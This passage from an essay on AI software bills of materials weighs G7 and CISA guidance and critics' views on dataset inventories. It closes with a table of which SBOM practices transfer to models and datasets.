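The G7 agencies treat AI systems as software, so they consider ordinary SBOMs "still remain valid" and add the AI elements to them. CISA likewise says its minimum elements apply to AI, though AI systems may need more. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says an SBOM for AI cannot improve security by itself and has to be connected to security advisories and tools such as vulnerability scanners. That is sound advice for code, but far fewer such tools and advisories exist for datasets.

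Sherman argues more broadly against "AI exceptionalism", the habit of treating AI data as if it had nothing to do with decades of work on data security. NIST's existing control for protecting stored information applies to weights on a server, and the methods banks use to investigate who owns and influences a business can also be used to vet suppliers. He makes two exceptions, poisoning and backdoors, which call for filtering the data and testing the model's behaviour.

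His division fits the four assumptions well. Hashes, access limits and supplier checks work on photographs much as they do on code, but problems arise with what a model learns from the photographs. An inventory can't detect poisoned data, but once somebody has found it by other means, the inventory shows which models need retraining.

Friedman and Leiserson support AIBOMs but think the G7 list is a poor minimum. They object that the G7 agencies call the elements "not mandatory", which makes it hard to treat them as a minimum. This objection is not very convincing, because CISA's minimum elements don't create new requirements either, and people still treat those as a baseline. Their complaint that the elements are vague is stronger, because two suppliers could fill in "security controls" so differently that no program could compare the answers. They also fault the G7 agencies for not developing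 the list through an open process with industry and researchers, like the one used for the original SBOM.

They would start with a smaller set of fields that developers can already fill in consistently, combined with a full SBOM for the system's software. They fear that without an agreed minimum, some companies will invest too little in transparency while others collect data that does little to reduce risk. Starting small seems right, as long as the set includes the facts that are hardest to recover later, such as a dataset's hash and its link to the model. It could leave out a long description of the model's architecture at first.

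Some critics doubt that a supplier's list proves much. In CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says minimum elements give buyers visibility but "do not create assurance". They list what the vendor says exists but don't prove that the vendor disclosed every component or that every dataset is lawful. According to the article, buyers still have to find out whether the document matches the running system. Keith Prabhu, who runs a consulting firm, says even a high-quality AI SBOM gives only a partial view of the risk, partly because an AI system's behaviour can change.

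Friedman, who has worked with SBOMs for ten years, responds to this kind of complaint by saying that they are basic hygiene and were never meant to solve every problem, a point he made to RedMonk. Signed statements from the training process can also address part of the objection, because they tie the list to particular files. A false entry in a signed list also gives the buyer a specific claim to hold the supplier to, unlike a vague assurance in a sales meeting.

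The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Gogia doesn't want buyers to abandon AI SBOMs. For riskier uses, he wants them included in a larger package with simulated attack results, data flow descriptions and incident response plans. The danger is that a buyer will accept the list in place of that package. The Hugging Face results show how easily this could happen, since all 97,940 AIBOMs had every required field but most didn't name any datasets.

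Listing datasets may also be worthwhile even where an automatic search is useless. Friedman and Leiserson argue that transparency improves the market, because buyers who can see where components came from can favour suppliers who choose them carefully. This benefit requires no vulnerability database or way to replace the data, provided the entries are true and buyers read them before signing a contract.

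### What transfers

| SBOM practice | Does it transfer? | What to do for models and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Listing code libraries | **Yes** | Make an ordinary SBOM for the training machines as well as for the product |
| Confirming a file by its hash | **Yes** | Hash weights and data even though they are not executable, and state which files the hash covers |
| Signing the list and reissuing it with each release | **Yes** | Treat retraining as a new release |
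| Identifying a component by name and version | **With changes** | Add the ancestor of each converted or fine-tuned model; for datasets, add parent datasets and a hash for each file |
| Recording dependencies | **With changes** | State which datasets trained, tested or supply information to each model, even if the product runs without them |
| Looking up known flaws | **With changes** | Search by package for loading software; for weights and datasets, also check the makers' notices and record where and when |
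| Replacing a bad component | **With changes** for models, test data and lookup data | Replace the item and repeat the tests it affects |
| Replacing bad training data | **No** | Retrain from weights that never encountered the data, and keep the old dataset on the list while affected models remain in use |
| Treating a missing entry as proof that the product is unaffected | **No** for training data, unless the maker has disclosed all of it | Answer "unknown" and ask the maker of the base model |
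| Treating a complete form as a sign of good records | **No**, and it is risky for code too | Check a sample of entries against the files and the evidence behind them |
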